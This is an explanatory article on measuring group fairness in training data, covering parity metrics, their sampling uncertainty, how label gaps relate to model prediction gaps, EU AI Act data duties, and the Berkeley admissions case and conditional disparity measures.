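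The 26 model metrics formed seven clusters and the four dataset metrics formed three. The difference and the ratio shared a cluster, and the other two clusters each contained a single metric. One was consistency, which measures whether similar people have the same label, and the other was smoothed differential fairness, which compares the logarithms of the groups' label rates. The researchers recommend choosing the type of fairness that matters and reporting one metric per cluster.

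The study's design makes the difference and the ratio likely to agree. Random splits of a single file produce tables that differ only slightly, so when the gap is wider in one split, both metrics usually show it. The comparison also included the files after reweighing, a correction that weights rows so that the groups' label rates match. Reweighing moved the difference to 0 and the ratio to 1 in every split, and at parity all such metrics must agree. The study supports using either metric to monitor one file over time. It doesn't show that they would rank different files in the same order, and they rank Adult and Census KDD in opposite orders.

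*Fair Enough* also labels each file fair or unfair, counting a difference between −0.1 and 0.1 or a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. The two metrics gave the same verdict on all seven files, but the verdicts don't always match the published values. German credit has a median difference of −0.097 and a median ratio of 0.865, both within the fair ranges, yet the verdict is unfair. A heart disease file has medians of −0.313 and 0.411, both outside the fair ranges, yet the verdict is fair. The ratio's verdict can also depend on which group's rate is divided by the other's. Rates of 0.50 and 0.41 give a ratio of 0.82, which is fair, or 1.22 with the groups swapped, which is unfair.

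Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) approach the same problem more cautiously. They sample many classifiers on a given dataset, compute 16 model metrics for each, including the difference and the ratio, and average the correlations between metrics over 30 rounds. They treat the resulting groups of metrics as specific to that dataset and type of model, so an analyst has to repeat the procedure when either changes.

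### How much of a gap could be chance

None of the rankings above accounts for chance. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), which analyses Adult, says that researchers often use fairness criteria "as a score without statistical control". Chance matters if a lender's file of applicants is a sample, or if the question is whether the lender's practice would produce the same gap again. If the question is only what the lender did with the applicants in the file, chance doesn't matter, since the lender approved exactly 20 more per hundred from group a.

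The difference on the loan file has a standard error of 0.031, so its 95% confidence interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.031 = 0.14 to 0.26.

For the ratio, the usual method works with the logarithm, because ratios are lopsided. The standard error of ln(p_d/p_a) is the square root of

(1 − p_a)/(number of approvals in a) + (1 − p_d)/(number of approvals in d) = 0.50/300 + 0.70/120 = 0.0075,

which is 0.087. The interval for the logarithm is −0.511 ± 0.170, and converting back gives a ratio of 0.51 to 0.71. The loan file's gap is therefore beyond the usual limits of 0.1 and 0.8 even after allowing for chance. Phi has an interval of about 0.14 to 0.26, almost the same as the difference. KL's is much wider for its size, at roughly 0.03 to 0.14.

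The same formulas give these intervals for the benchmark files.

| File and attribute | Rows | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 45,222 | 0.192 to 0.206 | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| Census KDD, sex | 284,556 | 0.074 to 0.077 | 0.24 to 0.26 |
| COMPAS, race | 5,278 | 0.105 to 0.159 | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| German credit, age | 1,000 | 0.073 to 0.226 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| German credit, sex | 1,000 | 0.012 to 0.138 | 0.82 to 0.98 |

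Only some of the disagreements between metrics are therefore larger than sampling noise. Adult has the larger difference and Census KDD the more extreme ratio by margins far wider than the intervals, so more data would not make the metrics agree. COMPAS and German credit by age also swap places between the difference and the ratio, but their intervals overlap so much that either could have the larger gap on both. The tie between Census KDD and German credit by sex is also uncertain, because the true difference in German credit could be almost nothing or nearly twice that in Census KDD. German credit by age fails the four-fifths test at 0.79, but its interval reaches 0.90, so passing or failing is weak evidence about the underlying rates.

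Missing data can add more uncertainty than sampling. *Beyond Internal Data* considers an auditor who has a bank's records without the group column and a separate census table that includes it. In 25,000 simulated cases, the researchers estimated the gap in a model's decisions by averaging over the ways of joining the two tables. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.410 for the ratio and 0.151 for the difference. The scales aren't directly comparable, but the researchers note that a small shift in the underlying probabilities can change a ratio a lot.

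Chance also inflates KL, by an amount that is easy to estimate. If two groups have the same true rate p, their observed rates will still differ a little. For small gaps, KL is about (p_a − p_d)²/[2p(1 − p)]. The average squared gap that chance produces is p(1 − p)(1/n_a + 1/n_d), where n_a and n_d are the numbers of rows in each group. Multiplying the two cancels p(1 − p) and leaves

expected KL at parity ≈ ½(1/n_a + 1/n_d) nats.

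The result doesn't depend on the rate itself. For the loan file it is ½(1/600 + 1/400) = 0.002, so the observed 0.087 is about 42 times what chance would produce. The third lender, with only 10 applicants from group d, has the same KL of 0.087, but chance alone would produce about 0.05. (Strictly, this leaves out the small chance of an infinite KL.)

Dividing an observed KL by this expected value gives approximately the chi-square statistic. The result is 42 for the loan file, where the exact chi-square is 39.4, and 1.7 for the third lender, where it is 1.6. An analyst who has only a published KL in nats and the group sizes can test for a gap larger than chance by checking whether the result exceeds 3.84. For German credit by sex, the result is 0.013/0.0023, or about 5.5. This is not far above 3.84, but the gap is probably real.

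The absolute difference has the same upward bias, which distorts any ranking that mixes small and large datasets. A dataset with 20 people in each group and identical true rates has an expected KL of about 0.05, so it would rank as more unequal than COMPAS, whose KL is 0.035.

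## Whether a gap in the labels predicts a gap in the model

A lender that measures the gap in its labels usually wants to know how large a gap a model trained on them will have in its predictions. If the label gap reliably forecast the prediction gap, the lender could skip many training runs.

### 1,600 training runs

Shome and colleagues tested this directly on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank's marketing records and a US survey of medical spending. Three of these have two sensitive attributes, which gives eight pairings of dataset and attribute. For each pairing they trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and AdaBoost (the last two combine many trees) on 50 random splits of the data, using 75% of the rows for training, for a total of 1,600 runs.

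In each run they computed the demographic parity difference and the disparate impact ratio for both the training labels and the model's predictions. They rescaled all the values so that higher meant more bias, whichever group was ahead. Then they calculated the rank correlation between each measure's label and prediction values across the 50 runs, which shows whether runs with larger label gaps also tended to have larger prediction gaps. It doesn't show whether the gaps were the same size, because the correlation would still be perfect if a model doubled every label gap.

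When the models trained on all the training rows, the correlations were mostly weak. Shome and colleagues reasoned that 50 large samples from the same file are too alike, so they looked for a smaller sample size that would make the samples vary more without making the models much worse. Accuracy held up in most cases with 60% of the training rows, but not with 50%. With the 60% samples, the label gap and the prediction gap mostly rose and fell together.

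Shome and colleagues conclude that label metrics can give early warning when the data fed to a model change, and can help avoid some training runs. When they varied the number of columns, starting with three and adding one at a time, the correlation between label and model metrics mostly vanished, because the label metrics ignore every column except the label and the group. They recommend that developers who are still choosing columns test both before and after training.

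### Why the link weakened with more data

Across random samples of 75% of the Adult file, the label gap between men and women averages 0.199, with a standard deviation of only about 0.002. In German credit, which has 1,000 rows, the standard deviation is about 0.02. Keeping only 60% of the rows in each training sample nearly doubles both standard deviations. Because the label gap on Adult barely changes from run to run, it can't explain much of the variation in the predictions, some of which comes from the models' random starting points. This is a simpler explanation than the one Shome and colleagues suggest, which is that models with enough training data learn to get around some of the bias in it.

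The split also makes a positive correlation less likely. If the training rows happen to have a larger gap than the whole file, the remaining rows must have a smaller one, so a model's gap on them will tend to be smaller too, even if the model has corrected nothing. Larger training samples would make this effect more visible, because their label gap varies less for other reasons.

The study therefore supports using label metrics to follow changes in one dataset over time, if the changes are large enough to show. Shome and colleagues did not correct for running many significance tests and based their conclusions on general trends. They say that the practical use of the correlations remains unclear.

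### Both gaps on seven pairings

Ceccon and colleagues trained models without the sensitive attribute and averaged the demographic parity difference of the predictions over ten repetitions. The table compares those averages with the label gaps in the original files. It leaves out their chest X-ray data because the models trained on it predicted 14 diseases separately.

| File and attribute | Label gap | Logistic regression | Random forest | Support vector classifier |
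|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities, ethnicity | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Adult, sex | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| German credit, age | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.15 (image model) | | |
| Employment in US census data, race | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

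The largest label gaps led to the largest prediction gaps, and the smallest led to a small one. In the middle of the table, the label gap is a poor predictor. German credit and COMPAS have similar label gaps, but the prediction gap is two to four times as large on COMPAS. The German credit figure is uncertain because each test set had only 100 customers, of whom about 19 were 25 or under.

All four dataset metrics rank the seven rows in roughly the order of their prediction gaps, with the gaps for the tabular files taken from logistic regression. The rank correlation is about 0.8 for the difference and KL, 0.85 for the ratio and 0.9 for phi. Seven rows are too few to show that one metric predicts better than another. Phi's lead depends on ranking COMPAS (0.130) just ahead of German credit (0.128), and if those two swapped places, phi would do no better than the difference.

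Widening a gap in this way is called bias amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners' work, defines it as the prediction gap minus the label gap. Its size depends on the model's mistakes. Suppose a model trained on the loan file wrongly approves 60 applicants from group a and wrongly refuses 30, so its approval rate for the group is 0.55 instead of 0.50. In group d it wrongly approves 28 and wrongly refuses 40, so the rate is 0.27 instead of 0.30. The gap grows from 0.20 to 0.28. The extra 0.08 comes from the 0.05 rise in group a's approval rate and the 0.03 fall in group d's.

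COMPAS is the clearest case of amplification in the table. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) used causal methods on the same data and also found that logistic regression made the racial bias worse. The amplification probably happens because the other columns predict reoffending poorly, with a balanced accuracy below 0.70, and the two labels are almost equally common. Many defendants' scores then fall near the model's cut-off, so a small shift in one group's average score moves many people across it.

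### One table, three prediction gaps

A cut-off can amplify a gap. As an extreme case, suppose 51% of the labels in group a are positive and 49% in group d, with 1,000 people in each group, and the model sees only the group. The most accurate model predicts a positive label for everyone in group a and a negative label for everyone in group d. It is right 51% of the time, and its prediction gap is 1. The label metrics are all near parity, with a difference of 0.02, a ratio of 0.96, a phi of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 0.0008, and the gap in the labels could easily be due to chance.

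A much larger label gap can disappear in the same way. If the rates are 45% and 5%, the most accurate model that uses only the group as input predicts a negative label for everyone, so its prediction gap is zero. This file is far more unequal than the first by every label metric.

The gap in the model also depends on the other columns. Suppose a lender approved 300 of 500 applicants from group a and 200 of 500 from group d. The difference is 0.20, the ratio 0.67, phi 0.20 and KL 0.081. The model uses one other column as input, but not the group.

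| The other column | The most accurate model | Accuracy | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, which matches the group exactly | Approves all of group a and none of group d | 60% | 1.00 |
| Income, which decided every application | Repeats the lender's decisions | 100% | 0.20 |
| Day of the week, unrelated to group or label | Treats everyone alike | 50% | 0 |

All three files have the same two-by-two table, so any metric computed from that table has the same value for all three. In the first file, postcode is a perfect proxy. Real files fall between these cases, with many columns that each carry some information about the group, the label or both.

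### Equal labels, unequal predictions

Shome and colleagues write that a model can't be biased against a group if its training data are unbiased, so they think its predictions are unlikely to show more bias than the labels. COMPAS is a counterexample to the second claim. The first also fails if "unbiased" means the labels pass a parity test, as the following file shows.

| | Group a, approved | Group d, approved | Both groups, approved |
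|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 220 of 400 | 70 of 100 | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Renters | 30 of 100 | 180 of 400 | 210 of 500 (42%) |
| All | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The lender approved 50% of each group, so all four metrics indicate parity. A model whose only input is home ownership is most accurate when it approves homeowners and refuses renters. It then approves 80% of group a and 20% of group d, a gap of 0.60. Adding the group column as an input would not change its decisions, because in each group the lender approved more than half of the homeowners and fewer than half of the renters.

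The remark is true under a stronger condition. If the group is unrelated to the label and all the other columns taken together, a model can learn a gap only from chance patterns in the sample. Checking this requires every column in the file. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), a study of facial expression recognition, argues that a dataset with little dependence between labels and groups can still produce a model with unequal error rates if the model's design or training introduces a bias.

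### How proxies pass on a gap

Ceccon and colleagues measured proxies by training a second model to guess each person's group from the other columns and scoring it by AUC, where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. They also changed positive labels in group d's training rows to negative, but left the test rows unchanged. The table shows the results for logistic regression when they changed all of those labels, which raises the label gap to group a's positive rate.

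| File and attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Label gap in training, before and after | Prediction gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.38, 0.45 | 0.37, 0.40 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.55, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.70 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.20, 0.31 | 0.18, 0.25 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.15, 0.73 | 0.06, 0.27 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.13, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.12 |
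| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.06, 0.57 | 0.06, 0.09 |

For Adult by sex, the label gap rose by 0.11 and the prediction gap by 0.07, more than half as much. For employment, the label gap rose by 0.50 and the prediction gap by only 0.03. On COMPAS, the label gap more than quadrupled while the prediction gap halved.

When proxies for the group are weak, a model that isn't given the group can't apply the harsher labels to group d alone, so it becomes harsher to everyone. On COMPAS, the share of defendants without a new offence whom logistic regression classified correctly fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. The support vector classifier predicted reoffending for everybody, so its prediction gap was zero. An analyst who compared only the two gaps would have concluded that corrupting the labels made the model fairer.

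But proxy strength alone doesn't predict amplification. Adult has much stronger proxies than COMPAS, yet its prediction gaps stayed close to its label gaps when the labels were unaltered. The proxies mattered most when the labels were wrong for one group. They also affected which repair worked. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the column most strongly correlated with marital status, the prediction gap on Adult shrank sharply, but removing the column most strongly correlated with race hardly changed the employment model.

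Their experiments are also relevant to whether a dataset metric should depend on group size. When they dropped 80% of the women from Adult's training rows, the label rates stayed the same, so the difference, the ratio and KL did too. Phi would have fallen from 0.22 to about 0.12. Logistic regression's prediction gap stayed at 0.18, so phi's fall would have been misleading.

Theory suggests that group size can matter in other settings. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when groups differ in size and variance, standard training can produce a model that mostly learns the majority's traits and needs additional training to learn the rest. Ceccon and colleagues saw the clearest widening on a tabular dataset only when they removed every woman from Adult's training rows. The gap in predictions then rose from 0.18 to 0.20, and the gap in the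 share of high earners correctly identified rose from 0.08 to 0.21.

### Different models, same labels

Vasquez and colleagues trained four families of model on each dataset for which they had published label metrics. For the census incomes, they used neural networks that differed in their activation function, the step that lets a network learn curved relationships, and one family had none. For the photographs they used four image architectures, and for the tweets four language models, including BERT and GPT-2. None of the models took the sensitive attribute as an input.

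The prediction gap varied between model families on every dataset, although the label gap was the same for each family. On the "lawman" photographs, MobileNet, a small image model, widened the gap most. For the census and the tweets, the paper's two accounts of which family widened the gap contradict each other. The results are good evidence that the choice of model affects the prediction gap, but they don't show which model to choose.

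DispaRisk, the method that Vasquez and colleagues propose, is meant to forecast these differences. An analyst trains one model from a family, measures its average surprise at the true labels on new rows for each group, and subtracts group d's average from group a's. Surprise has the same meaning here as in the KL divergence. A model that is uncertain about a group tends to give its members the more common label, which can widen or narrow the gap depending on which group is ahead. The method captures information that label counts can't, but it requires training a model, so it loses much of the effort saved by testing early. The evidence that it works is thin because it covers only four model families on each dataset.

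The prediction gap also depends on the cut-off for a positive prediction. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* trained a logistic regression on Adult and tried every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99. The fairness metrics varied widely with the cut-off, so the same label gap corresponded to a range of prediction gaps.

*Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, describes work on bias as still largely diagnostic. Researchers measure a model's bias and then try to reduce it, but they have no theory for predicting a model's behaviour from the design of its dataset.

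### What happens after a repair

If the label gap determined the prediction gap, removing the label gap would also remove the prediction gap. Xiao and colleagues tested Correlation Tuning, which sets phi to zero by changing some entries in the group column, on ten tasks (five datasets with two sensitive attributes each). They trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on each task and repeated each experiment 20 times.

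On average, the gap in positive prediction rates fell by 57.4%, or 0.054. For logistic regression, it fell from 0.18 to 0.06 on COMPAS by race and from 0.09 to 0.04 on Adult by race. Accuracy hardly changed. The second version of the method, which searches for the best number of rows to move, reduced the gap less (by 46.9%) but did better on two metrics that compare error rates.

A sizeable gap therefore remained in models trained on data at parity on every metric. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gap to proxy features. The experiment doesn't cleanly test the effect of fair labels, though, because the labels stayed the same.

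FairPrep's comparison of four repairs shows that a better score before training can also be worthless.

| Repair | Adult, sex: difference | Adult, sex: ratio | COMPAS, race: difference | COMPAS, race: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.195 | 0.36 | −0.135 | 0.79 |
| Reweighing | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Learned Fair Representations | −0.043 | 0.60 | −0.008 | 0.79 |
| Disparate Impact Remover | −0.195 | 0.36 | −0.135 | 0.79 |
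| Optimised Pre-processing | −0.050 | 0.82 | −0.054 | 0.91 |

Each difference here is the disadvantaged group's rate minus the advantaged group's. Learned Fair Representations, which rewrites the rows to hide the group, cut the number of positive labels among the 5,278 COMPAS defendants from 2,795 to 161. The difference nearly vanished because almost nobody still had a positive label, but the ratio did not change. In the German credit data, the same method made every label positive, which gives perfect parity but leaves a model nothing to learn.

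The Disparate Impact Remover, a repair by Feldman and colleagues, has the opposite problem because it leaves the labels alone, so the gap measured in them cannot change. FairPrep's developers take the unchanged scores as a sign that the method does little by itself, but finding out whether it weakened the proxies requires training a model.

The published model results cover only reweighing on Adult with logistic regression. Reweighing, which closed the label gap, also kept the prediction gap closer to zero at most cut-offs, with similar balanced accuracy. Some fluctuation remained.

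### What EU law asks of training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring and hiring, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Providers must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article does not specify a metric or threshold.

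A lender could therefore report any of the four metrics as part of its examination, but a good score wouldn't establish that the data are unlikely to lead to discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" with three measures: the balance of group sizes, the strength of the proxies, and a sign of label bias based on how well a trained model separates positive from negative cases in each group. They offer no thresholds, and on COMPAS the third measure barely changed when they corrupted the labels. They also warn that testing a model on data with the same faulty labels as its training data can hide the fault.

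The duty does not apply yet. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

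## Whether unequal labels are evidence of unfairness

All four metrics measure distance from parity without identifying its cause, so a lender that finds a gap in its labels still has to decide what the gap means. The loan file would get the same scores whether the lender had refused 80 good applicants from group d or fewer people in group d could afford the loans they asked for. Most toolkits and repair methods nevertheless treat distance from parity as a fault.

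### Two assumptions about the same gap

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the quality a decision maker cares about from the records used in its place. A college may care about applicants' potential but see only their test scores and grades. Nobody can observe potential directly, so any claim that the college treats groups fairly needs an assumption about how potential relates to the records. The paper describes two such assumptions.

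The accuracy assumption, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the records are nearly correct, so a group with lower scores is less prepared on average. The equality assumption, "we're all equal", is that ability is distributed in nearly the same way in every group, so a gap in scores comes from the test or from how society has treated people. They cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, worked differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

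Under the accuracy assumption, 50% of group a and 30% of group d deserved a loan, so the loan file's difference of 0.20 reflects a real difference between the applicants. Massaging the file to parity with total approvals unchanged would make 96 correct labels wrong. Under the equality assumption, the same share of each group deserved a loan, so the whole gap comes from the lender's errors. The lender wrongly refused at least 80 people from group d if that share was 50%, or wrongly approved at least 120 people from group a if it was 30%.

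The accuracy assumption is hard to defend for this file because the label is the lender's own decision, and assuming it is accurate means assuming that the lender judged people well. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the assumption with loan defaults as a stand-in for creditworthiness. Defaults depend less on the lender's opinion but are still an imperfect measure of creditworthiness, since a borrower may default because the lender charged a high interest rate.

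Arrest records raise the same problem. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes a case where two groups reoffend equally often but police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. In the COMPAS file, 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of white defendants have a recorded new offence within two years. If both groups reoffended equally often and police recorded no false offences, the police must have caught Black reoffenders 1.34 times as often as white ones. The file doesn't show whether they did.

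If recorded labels differ between groups, at least one of the two assumptions must be false, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out. Both would be false if, for example, 50% of group a and 40% of group d deserved a loan. Half of the gap of 0.20 would then be real and half would be error, but the two-by-two table wouldn't change.

The case for aiming at parity depends on groups being nearly equal in the quality that matters. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a procedure that gives the groups nearly equal outcomes does not discriminate, even if the records are biased. If the groups aren't equal, the same procedure can be unfair to the group that is better at the task, because its members get worse decisions than less able people in the other group.

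The equality assumption can also be a moral one. A college might accept that applicants from poorer neighbourhoods are less prepared today, but think it shouldn't hold the quality of their schools against them. It would then treat the groups as equal without believing that they are. Better data on applicants' current abilities would not settle a disagreement with the college, because the disagreement is about which abilities should count and at what point in life.

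### Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. With these rounded rates, the demographic parity difference is 0.09, phi is 0.09 and KL divergence is 0.017. The disparate impact ratio is 0.795, just below the four-fifths threshold.

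Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell published the case in *Science* in 1975. They found that the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, then looked for the departments responsible. The six largest, which later accounts label A to F, had the following results.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Difference, men minus women | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | −0.20 | 1.33 |
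| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | −0.05 | 1.08 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | −0.02 | 1.06 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | −0.01 | 1.19 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | 0.14 | 0.68 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 0.68 times the men's because most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and 51% of the men applied to one of them, compared with 7% of the women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

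Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, average each sex's admission rates across six departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. This compares the sexes as if they had applied to the departments in the same proportions. The averages are 39% for men and 43% for women. Women's lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, both averages are 33%.

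### Explained and unexplained differences

Researchers have turned this reasoning into measures that take another column into account. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, split the demographic parity difference into a part that an explanatory column accounts for and a part that it doesn't. For each category i of that column, such as a department, they average the two groups' acceptance rates to get m_i. This stands for the rate both groups would have had if the decision maker had treated them alike. Then

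explained difference = Σ m_i × (share of group a in category i − share of group d in category i),

and the unexplained difference is whatever remains of the total.

Their example is a university with two programmes and 1,000 applicants of each sex. Men are group a and women are group d.

| | Medicine | Computer science | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 50 of 200 (25%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 41% |
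| Women accepted | 120 of 800 (15%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 19% |
| Average rate, m_i | 20% | 40% | |

The total difference is 0.22. The explained difference is

0.20 × (0.20 − 0.80) + 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.12 + 0.24 = 0.12,

which leaves 0.10 unexplained. That is also the gap within each programme. To repair the training data, Žliobaitė and colleagues use a version of massaging that changes labels separately within each programme. The repaired file would still have acceptance rates of 36% for men and 24% for women, so all four metrics would still show a gap. They argue that removing the rest would discriminate against men.

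The size of the explained part depends on the choice of average rate. Using the programmes' actual overall rates, 17% and 43%, would raise it to 0.26 × 0.60 = 0.156 and cut the unexplained part to 0.064. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject these rates because the bias against women makes the programme most women choose look more selective than it is, so part of the discrimination would be counted as explained.

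In the six Berkeley departments, the total difference is 0.142 and the explained difference is 0.178. The unexplained difference is therefore −0.036, in favour of women.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a related measure as standard evidence in European discrimination cases. An analyst computes Amazon's demographic disparity (group d's share of the refusals minus its share of the approvals) within each category, calls it DD_i, and then averages the results weighted by the number of people in each category:

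conditional demographic disparity = Σ (n_i / n) × DD_i.

In the six Berkeley departments combined, women were 46% of the applicants refused and 32% of those admitted, a disparity of 0.14. Wachter and colleagues report that after conditioning on department, women are 40% of those refused and 42% of those admitted. Their table lists 313 admitted men in department B, but the 63% admission rate that Freedman and colleagues use corresponds to 353. With 353, the shares are 39% and 41%. Either way, the disparity becomes slightly negative.

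Part of their argument concerns a test that European courts have sometimes applied, which asks whether the protected group makes up most of the people a rule disadvantages. Women were only 46% of those refused at Berkeley, so the test would not indicate discrimination even before conditioning on department. The lender would also pass, since group d received 280 of the 580 refusals, or 48%. The test protects small groups least. If a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees disadvantaged all 10 Black employees, it could pass by also disadvantaging 10 white employees.

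Wachter and colleagues want companies to produce figures on disparity, and courts to decide how much disparity is too much and which columns it is reasonable to condition on. They also warn against searching every combination of columns for a gap, because some gaps will appear by chance.

### When the explanation is biased

The choice of explanatory column can change the result. Suppose the loan file has another column with two values, and the lender's decisions divide as follows.

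| Value of the extra column | Group a approved | Group d approved | Rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 of 450 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| 2 | 30 of 150 | 60 of 300 | 20% |

The totals are still 300 of 600 and 120 of 400. The new column explains the whole difference of 0.20, and the conditional demographic disparity is zero. If the column records whether an applicant earns enough to repay the loan, it seems fair to conclude that this explains the gap. But the column could instead record whether the applicant lives outside a neighbourhood that the lender avoids. Žliobaitė gives this practice, known as redlining, as an example of indirect discrimination. Banks refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, which had far more non-white residents than average, but treated neighbours alike whatever their race. After conditioning on neighbourhood, the statistics would no longer show the discrimination.

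Many real columns are partly legitimate and partly biased. Suppose the column is a credit score, coded 1 for high, and earlier unfair refusals moved 100 members of group d from the high band to the low one. If they had stayed in the high band and the approval rate within each band had been the same, the lender would have approved 40 more of them, raising group d's approval rate from 30% to 40%. Half of the original gap therefore comes from the earlier refusals, but the conditional measures count the whole gap as explained.

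Žliobaitė and colleagues limit their method to cases where the law or an expert has chosen the explanatory column, and they assume that the historical decisions contain no redlining. They suggest that working hours may be a reasonable explanation of a pay gap between the sexes, but that being a "husband" or "wife" is not, because it gives nearly the same information as sex. Even working hours are open to dispute, because women in the Adult file work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, and some of that difference may come from unequal duties at home.

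Under EU law, this choice depends on whether the disadvantage can be justified. According to *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023), an employer whose education requirement disadvantages an ethnic group may be able to defend it, but only by showing that the job requires that level of education and that no less discriminatory alternative would work. A correlation between education and past hiring decisions would not be enough. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses background knowledge to identify which features act as unjustified proxies in a single decision, but somebody still has to supply that knowledge.

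Department choice at Berkeley is open to the same objection. Bickel and colleagues thought the admissions committees were largely fair, but that women had not had equal opportunities. They concluded that socialisation and education had steered women towards fields that were more crowded and had less funding. Some departments may also have discouraged women from applying. The conditional figures suggest that committees treated male and female applicants similarly, but they can't show whether women had the same chance of a graduate education.

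The figures also leave out applicants' qualifications. If the women who applied to department D were better qualified than the men, its nearly equal admission rates could be a sign of discrimination. d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) point out in *Conscientious Classification* that an auditor can't assume that a dataset contains everything that affected the outcome. Adding columns is of limited help, because each one divides people into smaller categories, and department B already had only 25 female applicants.

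### Parity that hides harm

The four metrics can also miss unfairness entirely, because equal label rates may come from unequal treatment.

A label that measures its target less accurately in one group can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose 30% of defendants in group a and 20% in group d reoffend within two years, and police arrest half of group a's reoffenders and three-quarters of group d's. The dataset then records a new offence for 15% of each group, and all four metrics show no gap. A judge who relied on the dataset would treat the groups as equally risky, although members of group d are a third less likely to reoffend.

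Another cause is that the dataset leaves some people out. Suppose 600 people from group a and 400 from group d ask about a loan, and the lender's staff turn some of them away before they can apply.

| | Group a | Group d |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about a loan | 600 | 400 |
| Turned away before applying | 100 | 240 |
| Rows in the file | 500 | 160 |
| Approved | 300 | 96 |
| Approval rate in the file | 60% | 60% |
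| Approval rate among all who asked | 50% | 24% |

The disparate impact ratio is 1.00 in the file but 0.48 among everyone who asked. Conditioning on another column wouldn't reveal this, because the people turned away have no rows. Only data from outside the file can reveal it, such as a log of enquiries or figures for the local population. A file of loan repayments can mislead in a similar way. If the lender held group d to a stricter standard and approved only its safest applicants, that group could repay at the same rate as group a or a higher one.

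Gaps can also cancel out when an analyst checks two attributes separately. Suppose a lender records each of its 1,000 applicants as a man or a woman, and as under 40 or older.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100 of 250 (40%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 50% |
| 40 or over | 150 of 250 (60%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four metrics are at parity for sex and for age, but the lender approved 40% of younger men and of older women, and 60% of younger women and of older men. That is a difference of 0.20 and a ratio of 0.67. *The Fairness Field Guide* explains that group statistics protect the average member of a group and don't guarantee fairness to its subgroups.

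The conditional measures miss this gap too. Women lead by 0.20 among applicants under 40, and men lead by 0.20 among older applicants, so the unexplained difference and the conditional demographic disparity both average to zero. An analyst has to look at each category separately, as in the Berkeley table.

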